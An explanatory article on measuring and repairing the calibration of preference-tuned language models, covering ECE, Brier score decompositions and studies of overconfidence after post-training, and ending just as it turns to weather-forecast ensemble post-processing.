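# Repairing the calibration of preference-tuned language models with weather forecast post-processing

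## What calibration is and how it is measured

Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the forecast events occur. A weather service's 70 percent forecasts are calibrated if rain falls on seven in ten of the days that receive them. The same test works for a large language model, which generates text and can give each of its answers a probability of being correct. About 70 percent of the answers with a confidence of 0.7 should be correct.

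Weather forecasts and language models both tend to be overconfident. Weather services have dealt with this for decades by post-processing, which means comparing a finished model's past forecasts with what happened and fitting a statistical correction, without changing the model itself. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reports that language models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after the first stage of training, but that later stages hurt this calibration even when accuracy improves. Whether post-processing would also work for language models depends on what the later training damages. Confidence scores can be wrong in scale (0.9 where 0.75 would be right), or they can fail to distinguish good answers from bad ones. A statistical correction can fix the first fault but not the second, and the common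 measures differ in which of these faults they detect.

### The stages of training

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers split a very large body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The resulting base model continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions. Instruction tuning then trains the model the same way on a much smaller set of requests paired with good responses, so that it learns to respond to a request instead of continuing it.

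In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. Developers fit a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices. They then adjust the language model to raise the predicted reward of its answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same comparisons but skips the reward model. For a prompt $x$ with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, it minimises

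$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\right),$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ the starting model, $\sigma$ the logistic function and $\beta$ a constant that sets how strongly the starting model holds the new one back. In words, the preferred answer should gain probability relative to the rejected one. RLHF and DPO are both forms of preference fine-tuning, and in either of them the comparisons can come from another AI system instead of people. Post-training is the wider term for everything after pretraining, and it also covers reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems.

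### Three ways to read a confidence

Token probabilities are the most direct source of a model's confidence. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter "B" is the model's confidence in answer B. For an answer of $T$ tokens, one multiplies the token probabilities and often takes the $T$-th root of the product, so that long answers do not get low confidence merely for being long. This measures the probability of only one wording, and a correct answer may have many wordings that split the probability.

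The user can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. This works on almost any task and through any interface, including commercial ones that hide token probabilities, but the numbers are crude. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for a confidence between 0 and 100 on questions of general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. For every model, the three most common numbers made up between 78 and 92 percent of all reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave exactly 100 on 68 percent of the questions, and was right on 79 percent of those. Every model's confidence separated right from wrong answers a little better on a scale of 0 to 20 than on the scale of 0 to 100, by a measure from signal detection theory.

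The third reading of confidence is agreement among samples. It is the reading most like a weather ensemble, in which a service runs its model many times and looks at the spread. One asks the language model the same question repeatedly, with some randomness in the generation, and takes the share of runs that give the same answer as the confidence. If 14 of 20 runs agree, the confidence is 0.7. For long answers, a person or a program must also decide which ones mean the same thing.

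These readings can disagree. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out, a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and poorly calibrated stated percentages, or the reverse, so a claim that a model "is calibrated" means little until one knows which reading it refers to. (They also count hedging and refusals as signals of confidence. Users do read these, but they come without a number.)

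### From the reliability diagram to a single error

Machine learning takes its standard definition from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every value $p$ between 0 and 1,

$$P(\text{answer is correct}\mid \text{confidence}=p)=p.$$

Calibration is a property of a set of answers, not of any single answer. One wrong answer given with 0.9 confidence does not show that a model is miscalibrated, because a calibrated model gets about one in ten such answers wrong.

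A reliability diagram plots confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of correct answers on the vertical axis. The points lie on the diagonal when calibration is perfect and below it when the model is overconfident. Meteorologists made such comparisons long before language models existed. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) tabulated 85 rain forecasts from the US Weather Bureau. Rain followed 7 percent of the forecasts in the lowest probability class, but only half of those in the highest class, which gave a chance of 80 percent or more. Brier advised the forecaster to adjust his scale.

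The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. One sorts the $N$ answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers $n_m$ in its bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m-\text{confidence}_m\bigr|.$$

Take a model that answers 100 questions and uses only two levels of confidence.

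| Confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 45 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 10 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.23. The model is overconfident at both levels, and more so at the lower one. Its confidence is still informative, because an answer at 0.9 is three times as likely to be right as an answer at 0.6, but the ECE does not measure this.

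### Scores that reward honesty

Brier had a practical worry. Forecasters who knew the scoring system could play it, announcing whatever would score well instead of what they believed. His remedy was to penalise the squared distance between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not:

$$B=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2.$$

A lower Brier score is better. In the example, 45 answers have a penalty of 0.01 each, 15 have 0.81, 10 have 0.16 and 30 have 0.36. The penalties total 25 over 100 answers, so the Brier score is 0.25. Brier's original version adds the errors for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so its values are twice as large as today's.

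To see why this score leaves no room for gaming, suppose a forecaster believes the chance is $q$ and announces $p$. The penalty she should expect is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q).$$

She cannot influence the last term, and the squared difference is zero only if she announces exactly what she believes. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define a strictly proper scoring rule by this property, that only an honest forecast gives the best expected score. Some reasonable-looking scores lack it. If the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, a forecaster with a belief of 0.75 would have an expected penalty of 0.375 if she reported it and only 0.25 if she claimed certainty. Under the Brier score, her expected penalty is 0.1875 if she reports her belief and 0.25 if she claims certainty.

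The logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is also strictly proper. Pretraining minimises this score over next tokens, so it favours accurate probabilities. The reward in RLHF is a prediction of what people prefer, and maximising it need not favour accurate probabilities. Even training with a proper score does not guarantee accurate probabilities outside the training data. Guo and colleagues found that a modern image classifier was more accurate but far more overconfident than a small network from the 1990s. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower its logarithmic score on them by raising its confidence, but its accuracy on new images does not justify the extra confidence.

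AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, depends only on the order of the confidences, not their scale. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means that the confidence is no better than guessing. The 55 right and 45 wrong answers in the example form 2,475 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 1,350 of them and 975 are ties, so the AUROC is 0.74. Halving every confidence would leave it unchanged. The six models that Dai and Wang tested scored between 0.74 and 0.88, so even a few round numbers can carry a fair amount of information.

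*Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (Delong and Wüthrich, 2026) takes up an older objection to AUROC by the statistician David Hand. AUROC amounts to an average over different trade-offs between false alarms and misses, and the weights in that average depend on the classifier being tested, so two classifiers are not measured in quite the same way. The objection matters more for choosing between models of similar quality than for deciding whether a confidence score carries any signal.

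All these measures can be computed from just a confidence and a right-or-wrong mark for each answer, and most benchmarks already provide the mark. But Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in the published reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

### Murphy's decomposition

The Brier score mixes errors in the scale of the probabilities with failures to distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. The meteorologist Allan Murphy separated the two with a three-part formula in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973), and the formula is still used in forecast verification.

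Suppose a model uses $K$ different confidence values. It gives the value $P_k$ to $n_k$ answers, of which a share $\bar o_k$ is right. The share of right answers overall, the base rate, is $\bar o$. The algebra that showed the Brier score to be proper also works inside each group, with the observed share $\bar o_k$ in place of the forecaster's belief, so the average penalty in group $k$ is $(P_k-\bar o_k)^2+\bar o_k(1-\bar o_k)$. Averaging over the groups gives

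$$B=\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}(P_k-\bar o_k)^2+\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}\,\bar o_k(1-\bar o_k).$$

The second sum is the variance of the outcomes within groups. The variance of all outcomes together is $\bar o(1-\bar o)$, and it equals the variance within groups plus the variance between them. The within-group part is therefore the total minus the between-group part, and substituting this yields

$$B=\underbrace{\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}(P_k-\bar o_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}}-\underbrace{\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}(\bar o_k-\bar o)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\bar o(1-\bar o)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

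Despite its name, the reliability term measures unreliability, so lower is better. Resolution is larger when the model's accuracy varies more between groups, and higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate, so for a given set of answers it is the same however confidence is assigned.

For the 100 answers, reliability is 0.6 × 0.15² + 0.4 × 0.35² = 0.0625. The base rate is 0.55, so resolution is 0.6 × 0.20² + 0.4 × 0.30² = 0.06 and uncertainty is 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475. Reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty is 0.0625 − 0.06 + 0.2475 = 0.25, as before.

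Replacing every 0.9 with 0.75 and every 0.6 with 0.25 lowers the reliability term to zero and the Brier score to 0.1875. Resolution stays at 0.06 and AUROC at 0.74, because each group keeps the same answers and the groups keep their order. *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition* (Siegert, 2017) showed that this kind of replacement can be used to define the terms. Reliability is how much recalibration lowers the Brier score (0.25 − 0.1875), and resolution is how much lower the recalibrated forecasts score than a constant forecast of the base rate (0.2475 − 0.1875).

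Zhu and Ebert, forecast specialists at the American and Australian weather agencies, conclude that statistical correction can in principle always enforce reliability but can never improve resolution. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores Reliability, Information Loss and Uncertainty* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) proves the corresponding result for every proper score. A map from old confidences to new ones can remove miscalibration, but it cannot recover information that the old confidences never contained. The drop to 0.1875 is also a best case, because the corrected values come from the same 100 answers used to score them.

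### The trouble with bins

With only two confidence values, answers can be grouped by value. Token probabilities can take thousands of values, with few repeats, so the analyst has to choose bins. The choice matters because errors of opposite sign cancel inside a bin, a weakness that *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) also notes. If 33 of the 40 answers at 0.6 in the example were right, instead of 10, the model would be too confident at 0.9 and not confident enough at 0.6. Ten equal-width bins would keep the two groups apart and give an ECE of 0.18. Two equal-width bins would put both groups in the upper bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.78, so the ECE would be zero.

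More data does not remove the difficulty. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) describes binned estimates as biased and highly sensitive to implementation, and adds that no estimator of the squared version of the error is consistent without further assumptions. If a model states its confidence as a percentage and mostly uses the same three numbers, most bins will be empty or nearly empty. Binning also affects Murphy's formula. Siegert explains that it replaces each forecast with its bin's average, so the three terms add up to the score of those averages rather than the score of the original forecasts.

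*Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2021) draws reliability diagrams for the same 92 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, using 9, 10 and 11 equal bins, and the three diagrams look drastically different. The paper's alternative, CORP, has no settings for the analyst to choose. It fits an isotonic regression, the non-decreasing step function from confidence to observed frequency that best matches the data, and uses each flat step as a bin. The only assumption is that a higher confidence should not mean a lower chance of being right.

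CORP also splits the score into three parts. Miscalibration is the original score minus the score after the isotonic correction, discrimination is the score of a constant base-rate forecast minus the corrected score, and uncertainty is the score of the constant forecast. The original score always equals miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty, and miscalibration and discrimination are never negative. The parts match Murphy's terms when accuracy rises with confidence from group to group, as in the original 100-answer example. They differ in the altered example, where the answers at 0.6 are more accurate than those at 0.9. Murphy's formula gives that model a small resolution of 0.00135 because it separates the groups, even though it ranks them in the wrong order. The isotonic fit merges the groups, which makes discrimination zero.

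The raw ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has a Brier score of 0.266 for rain forecasts at Niamey: 0.066 for miscalibration, minus 0.044 for discrimination, plus 0.244 for uncertainty. A constant forecast of the base rate would have scored 0.244. So one of the world's leading forecasting systems did worse there than a constant forecast, even though its forecasts contained real information about when it would rain. The overconfident model in the example also does worse than a constant forecast of the base rate, scoring 0.25 against 0.2475.

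Researchers already use the decomposition on language models. In *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers on a model's internal activations to predict whether a passage contains the answer to a question. They compared two sets of training examples and calibrated both classifiers on the same data. For one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the better set lowered the Brier score from 0.106 to 0.088. Discrimination accounted for 0.015 of that difference and miscalibration for only about 0.002, so further recalibration would not have closed the gap.

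Dimitriadis and Puke (2026) argue in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* that isotonic fits are prone to overfitting, which biases the terms of the decomposition, and that their behaviour in large samples remains unclear, particularly for time series. They fit a straight line instead, which is less flexible but allows significance tests on each term. Overfitting is a serious concern with a few hundred benchmark questions, because a flexible curve will show some miscalibration that is only noise.

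### Calibrated and uninformative

A forecaster who always states the base rate puts every case into a single group. The stated value equals the group's observed share, so the reliability term is zero. That share is also the overall share, so resolution is zero and the Brier score equals the uncertainty term. A language model that gave each of the 100 answers a confidence of 0.55 would have an ECE of zero, a Brier score of 0.2475 and an AUROC of 0.5.

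| Confidence on the same 100 answers | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As given (0.9 and 0.6) | 0.23 | 0.0625 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Recalibrated (0.75 and 0.25) | 0 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.1875 | 0.74 |
| Always 0.55 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2475 | 0.5 |

The constant forecast and the recalibrated model both have a perfect ECE, but the constant forecast doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado give a starker example, in which half of all inputs have a 90 percent chance of a positive outcome and the other half have a 10 percent chance. A classifier that always answers 0.5 is still perfectly calibrated.

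The same thing happens in practice. Dimitriadis and Puke compared three methods for forecasting extreme daily losses on a stock index future. International rules require banks to make this kind of forecast. The crudest method takes the loss threshold directly from the previous 250 trading days. It had by far the worst score and the lowest discrimination, yet it was the only one to pass the standard calibration test.

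## How preference fine-tuning changes a model's confidence

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 found that the model was well calibrated after pretraining but not after post-training. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, credit that report with first observing the effect and say they have since found it across different models and alignment methods. But comparing a model only before and after post-training does not show which stage harms calibration, and researchers still disagree about that.

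Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, studied the training stages separately. They instruction-tuned LLaMA-7B, a pretrained model with seven billion parameters, on one of two data sets: Alpaca, written by a GPT model, or OpenAssistant, written by volunteers. They measured the ECE on ordinary text, facts from Wikipedia, and MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. Instruction tuning generally raised the ECE. Alpaca harmed calibration more than OpenAssistant did, probably because its contents are more uniform, and the harm grew with each pass over the data.

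Zhu and colleagues then ran three passes of RLHF on the Alpaca-trained model and saw no significant further rise in ECE. This is weak evidence that preference fine-tuning doesn't harm calibration, because they ran RLHF with LoRA to save computing power. LoRA freezes the original parameters and trains a small number of added ones. In the same paper, it protected calibration during instruction tuning, where additional passes often changed the ECE by only about 0.001, so it may also be why RLHF looked harmless.

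### Why pretrained models are calibrated

Pretraining minimises a proper score over tokens, but users care about answers. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested whether calibration on tokens carries over to answers. They measured confidence by how much a model's sampled answers agreed, using a second model to shorten each answer so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same. Across four model families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, pretrained models were reliably well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence.

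Their explanation is that a miscalibrated model would have missed an easy way to lower its pretraining loss. Suppose a model is 70 percent confident on a group of questions and right on 60 percent of them. It could lower its loss by moving some probability away from its most likely answer on all of them. If the network can easily learn that adjustment, pretraining should already have produced it. Only one of the three steps in this argument has a full proof. The adjustment is easy to learn only if the model can estimate, before it writes the first word, how likely it is to end up at each answer. A model that reasons step by step often cannot, and pretrained models that answered this way were not reliably calibrated, so calibration can fail even without fine-tuning.

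Instruction-tuned models were not reliably calibrated in any style of answer. The theory gives no reason to expect them to be, since post-training does not minimise the pretraining loss.

### The damage in six pairs of models

Tuned models normally receive a question inside a chat template, a fixed layout that marks the turns of the user and the assistant. Earlier studies had tested tuned models only in this layout, so the layout, rather than the tuning, might have changed their confidence. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) separated the two effects in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* by testing six pretrained models and their tuned versions on MMLU questions, with and without the template. They measured confidence from the probabilities of the answer letters.

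| ECE on MMLU | Pretrained | Tuned, no template | Tuned, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

On average, post-training added 0.131 to the ECE and the template added another 0.027. The Brier score also got worse, by 0.065 and 0.015 respectively, even though the tuned models answered more questions correctly. These effects vary widely, and in each family they were larger for the smaller model. The paper uses "instruction tuning" for the whole of post-training, so these figures don't show which stage is responsible.

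Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked the models to state their confidence, for example as a percentage or on a scale from "very low" to "very high". The tuned models had a higher ECE than the pretrained ones in every comparison. But the pretrained models also did badly, with an ECE between 0.17 and 0.52 for percentages, so the good calibration of their probabilities doesn't extend to the confidence they state.

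### Errors at 95 percent confidence

The ECE averages over all answers, but some errors are more dangerous than others. If a system sends only answers with a confidence below 0.95 to a person for checking, nobody will check a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.97. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, counted such errors in five pairs of pretrained and tuned models. They used 22,267 factual questions with short answers and measured confidence as the length-corrected product of the token probabilities. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their counts of right and wrong answers at 0.95 or above.

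| Model | Confident errors, pretrained | Confident errors, tuned | Share of confident answers wrong, pretrained | Share of confident answers wrong, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 4% | 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 3% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 596 | 3% | 11% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 3% | 11% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 4% | 23% |

After preference tuning, the number of wrong answers given with a confidence of 0.95 or above rose by a factor of 10 to 35. A calibrated model would be wrong on at most 5 percent of its answers at this level. All five pretrained models met that standard, and none of the tuned ones did. Errors rose partly because the tuned models gave two to four times as many answers at this level, most of them right, and partly because the error rate among these answers was three to ten times as high.

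Two annotators checked 500 of the confident errors by hand and confirmed that 493 were errors, so faulty marking does not explain the rise after tuning. All the paper's tables show confident errors increasing severalfold, but the exact multiples are uncertain because the tables are inconsistent. Qwen3-8B has a 35-fold rise in one table and a tenfold rise in another, and accuracy falls after tuning in the main results but rises in the breakdown by data set.

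Huang and colleagues also tested three tuned models without the chat template, and conclude that the changed parameters account for most of the rise in confident errors. Their counts only partly support this. Llama 3 8B made 18 confident errors before tuning, 637 after tuning with the template, and 108 after tuning without it. Dropping the template removed about 85 percent of the increase for this model, two thirds for Qwen3-8B and half for Mistral-7B. The parameters clearly matter, since even without the template the tuned models made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the pretrained ones. But the template accounts for a much larger share of the increase here than on MMLU. It may matter more when a model has to write out a name than when it picks a letter, though neither study tests this.

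### Which stage does the damage

Developers have published a copy from each stage of training for a few models. Tülu 3, for example, starts from Llama 3.1 8B and goes through instruction tuning, DPO, and then reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. Huang and colleagues ran all four copies on the same questions.

They also looked at the first token of each answer, which largely determines the name the model gives. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads probability over possible first tokens. The margin is the gap between the two highest logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. A margin of 1.26 makes the top token 3.5 times as likely as the runner-up, and a margin of 2.02 makes it 7.5 times as likely.

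| Tülu 3 after | Confident errors | Share of confident answers wrong | First-token entropy | First-token margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 63 | 4% | 3.63 | 1.26 |
| Instruction tuning | 258 | 8% | 2.82 | 1.47 |
| DPO | 621 | 12% | 2.15 | 1.78 |
| Reinforcement learning on checked answers | 852 | 13% | 1.94 | 2.02 |

Every stage increased both the number of confident errors and the error rate among confident answers. DPO added the most confident errors, 363 of the 789, but instruction tuning raised the error rate slightly more. So Zhu and colleagues had good reason to blame instruction tuning, but their finding that the preference stage adds little does not hold for this series. The problem is not limited to preference tuning, since the last stage, in which a program judges the answers, also raised both figures. Because each stage builds on the one before, the series cannot show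 what DPO would do to a model fresh from pretraining.

In a second series, built on Mistral-7B, confident errors fell from 186 to 13 with instruction tuning and then rose to 655 with DPO. They fell at first because the instruction-tuned model answered in whole sentences, and its many harmless choices of wording pulled the average token probability below the 0.95 threshold. With the threshold at 0.80, the instruction-tuned model made more confident errors than the pretrained model (1,473 against 1,341).

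Measuring only the first token avoids this problem of length. At that token, instruction tuning cut the entropy from 3.15 to 1.98 but hardly changed the margin, which went from 1.59 to 1.47. DPO cut the entropy further, to 0.70, and widened the margin to 3.85. In this series, at least, instruction tuning concentrated probability on fewer answers, and DPO then made one of them much more likely than the rest.

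Instruction tuning often makes several passes over a small data set with one approved response per request, so it could cause overconfidence through overfitting, as in Guo and colleagues' image classifiers. Researchers have proposed three ways that preference fine-tuning could cause overconfidence, and all three could be true at once.

### Preference collapse

The RLHF objective, predicted reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model $\pi_0$, has an exact solution. If $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, the ideal tuned model gives two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ to a prompt $x$ probabilities in the ratio

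$$\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi(y_2\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_0(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_2\mid x)}\cdot \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{\beta}\right).$$

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the formula to show how a slight preference can become an extreme one. In their example, 51 percent of people prefer the first of two answers and 49 percent prefer the second. Under the usual model of such choices, a perfect reward model sets $\exp(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))$ to 51/49. If the starting model gives the two answers equal probability, the tuned model with $\beta=1$ chooses the first answer 51 percent of the time, which matches people's preferences. With $\beta=0.1$, the ratio 51/49 is raised to the tenth power, and the tuned model chooses the first answer 60 percent of the time. This rises to 98 percent with $\beta=0.01$ and 100 percent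 without any penalty.

The problem is worse when the starting model already strongly favours one answer. Suppose the model favours the first of two answers by 90 to 10 and people favour it by 70 to 30. Even with $\beta=1$, the two ratios multiply to 21 to 1, so the tuned model chooses the first answer 95 percent of the time, more often than either the starting model or people do. At the extreme, an answer that starts with no probability can never gain any, however much people like it. Xiao and colleagues call this preference collapse. They drew random pairs of answers from two small models and found that the starting model often gave one answer in a pair nearly all the probability, while the reward model's preferences were more even. Differences in length may explain part of this, because a longer answer's probability is the product of more token probabilities.

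All of this concerns preferences, where there may be no right answer. In their 2025 paper on restoring calibration, Xiao and colleagues argue that the effect spreads to factual questions, so that a tuned model puts nearly all its probability on one of the options A to D, whether or not that option is correct. If they are right, the token probabilities should be overconfident, and more so when $\beta$ is small.

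The mathematics is sound, but there is little evidence for the step from preferences to facts. The four tuned models in the 2025 paper had an ECE between 0.14 and 0.20 on multiple-choice questions, but the researchers had chosen them because they were poorly calibrated. They also did not test whether varying $\beta$ changed calibration. They left out Meta's tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B because it showed decent calibration in their tests, which weakens the case for a theory about preference alignment in general. It is hard to say by how much, because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.118 to 0.167 for the same model on a different set of questions, which is not far from the four that Xiao and colleagues counted as poor.

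### Reward models that favour confident wording

The second mechanism concerns stated confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took pairs of answers from a benchmark for reward models and added a random confidence score to each answer. In one test, they compared two copies of the same answer, one with a high score (7 to 10) and one with a low score (0 to 3). The reward models consistently preferred the copy with the high score, whether the answer was good or bad. When a good answer had a low score and a bad answer had a high one, the reward models picked the bad answer much more often than before.

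A language model trained with such a reward should learn to state high confidence regardless of how likely its answer is to be correct. Leng and colleagues tested two models on a set of common-sense questions before and after preference fine-tuning. The stated confidences covered a fairly wide range before fine-tuning and clustered at the top of the scale afterwards.

According to the paper, RLHF with an ordinary reward model makes calibration worse, but the reported results are mixed. When Llama 3 8B gave direct answers, RLHF lowered the ECE on four of six data sets. On the common-sense questions, the ECE fell from 0.208 to 0.173 because accuracy rose more than confidence did. Accuracy rose from 72 to 76 percent. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, which means that average confidence rose only from about 0.93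 to 0.94.

A comparison variant in the paper tests the mechanism better. In standard RLHF, the training prompts did not ask for a confidence score, so the reward model's bias had little opportunity to affect training. In the variant, a quarter of the single-turn prompts did ask for one, and the reward model stayed the same. The ECE of Llama 3 8B was then higher than after standard RLHF on five of the six data sets. On the common-sense questions, the ECE was 0.222 and accuracy was 77 percent, which implies an average confidence above 0.99. This is good evidence that the bias can cause overconfidence when training prompts ask for confidence scores. How often commercial training includes such prompts is unknown.

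### A loss that never stops pulling

The third mechanism is in the DPO loss itself. Write $\Delta$ for the margin between the preferred and the rejected answer, meaning how much more the first has gained in log probability since the start of training than the second. The loss for one pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, and its slope is

$$\frac{d}{d\Delta}\bigl[-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)\bigr]=-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta).$$

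The slope is negative for every finite margin, so training can always lower the loss by widening the margin. But the slope flattens quickly as the margin grows, because the factor $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ falls from 0.5 when $\beta\Delta$ is 0 to 0.007 when it is 5. How far the margin grows therefore depends on how long training lasts.

The DPO loss pushes the margin up without limit only because each pair of answers usually comes with a single verdict, with no opposing verdicts to balance it. If 100 people judged a pair, and 70 preferred one answer and 30 the other, the loss would be lowest at $\beta\Delta=\log(70/30)$, or about 0.85, and the margin would settle there. The logarithmic score in instruction tuning has the same weakness when each request has a single approved response.

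Huang and colleagues also argue that a model without the relevant knowledge will widen the margin by scaling up its final logits, which would make it overconfident on factual questions in general. The slope alone does not imply this, because it concerns pairs in the training data, and a model can also widen a margin by making the rejected answer less likely, without becoming more confident in its other answers.

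They tested the idea by running DPO on Mistral-7B for ten passes over the data, far more than is usual. The starting model made 1,615 confident errors. After one pass it made 1,630, after eight passes 2,409, and after ten 2,137. The first-token margin grew from 3.61 after the first pass to 4.51 after the tenth, and accuracy fell from 48 to 43 percent. So long training does widen margins and add confident errors, broadly as predicted, but a single pass did almost nothing. (A version of DPO with a cap on the margin held the errors roughly steady.)

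Contrary to the prediction, DPO did not cause runaway growth in Qwen3-8B's margin, which stayed at about 2.2. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model's high initial entropy explains this. The loss has the same slope for every model, so the slope alone cannot produce overconfidence. Yet the released version of Qwen3-8B has one of the largest increases in confident errors in the main comparison, so some other part of its post-training presumably caused the increase.

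### Guessing is not the same as miscalibration

Outsiders cannot repeat these before-and-after comparisons on the strongest current models, because developers do not release the pretrained versions and leave calibration out of their recent reports.

Outsiders can still measure how often a model guesses by taking the questions it failed to answer correctly and counting the share on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. A high guessing rate is different from poor calibration, though the two are easily confused. Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions. The first guesses on the other 40 with 10 percent confidence and gets 4 right. Its guessing rate is 100 percent, but its guesses are perfectly calibrated. The second declines 30 of the 40 and answers the other 10 with 90 percent confidence, getting 1 right. Its guessing rate is only 23 percent (9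 of 39), but it is badly overconfident when it guesses.

Whether a model should guess depends on the rewards as well as on its confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite an argument by Kalai and colleagues that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. Under that rule, a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" scores nothing, so even a perfectly calibrated model should always guess. If a wrong answer lost $c$ points, guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeded $c/(1+c)$. With a penalty of three points, the model should answer only when it is more than 75 percent sure.

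The difference between guessing and miscalibration matters for the repair, though it hardly matters to a user who sees only the answer, because a guess without a stated confidence looks just like knowledge. Changing the scoring rule can reduce guessing without making any stated confidence more accurate, and correcting the confidence may not stop a model from guessing. In Dai and Wang's tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave wrong answers with a stated confidence of 100, which is miscalibration however often the model guesses.

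## How weather services correct their forecasts

The simplest post-processing of weather forecasts adjusts one number. Later methods also use the day-to-day changes in the spread among repeated runs of the weather model. A language model that answers the same question many times produces a similar spread, but these methods have not yet been tested as a repair for preference-tuned models.

### Why forecasters run ensembles

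A numerical weather model starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere and computes, step by step, how that state will change. The estimate is never exact, and small errors in it grow until the forecast is useless. Vannitsem, Bremnes and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Postprocessing for Weather Forecasts*, name two further sources of error: the conditions at the edges of the region a model covers, and the model itself, which represents some processes badly because they are too small for its grid.

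A single run of a weather model might give a temperature of 20 °C, with no sign of how far off it could be. Forecasters therefore run the model several times from slightly different starting conditions, sometimes with different versions of its physics. The resulting ensemble typically has 5 to 50 members. If 15 of 50 members produce rain, the raw chance of rain is 30 percent.

Raw ensembles are usually biased, for example because the model's grid smooths over a valley and every run comes out too warm there. They are also usually underdispersed, meaning that the spread of their runs is too small for the errors they make. *Using Bayesian Model Averaging to Calibrate Forecast Ensembles* (Raftery, Gneiting and colleagues, 2005) explains that most ensembles vary only some of the sources of error, and those only in part, so the runs agree more than they should.

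### Checking the spread

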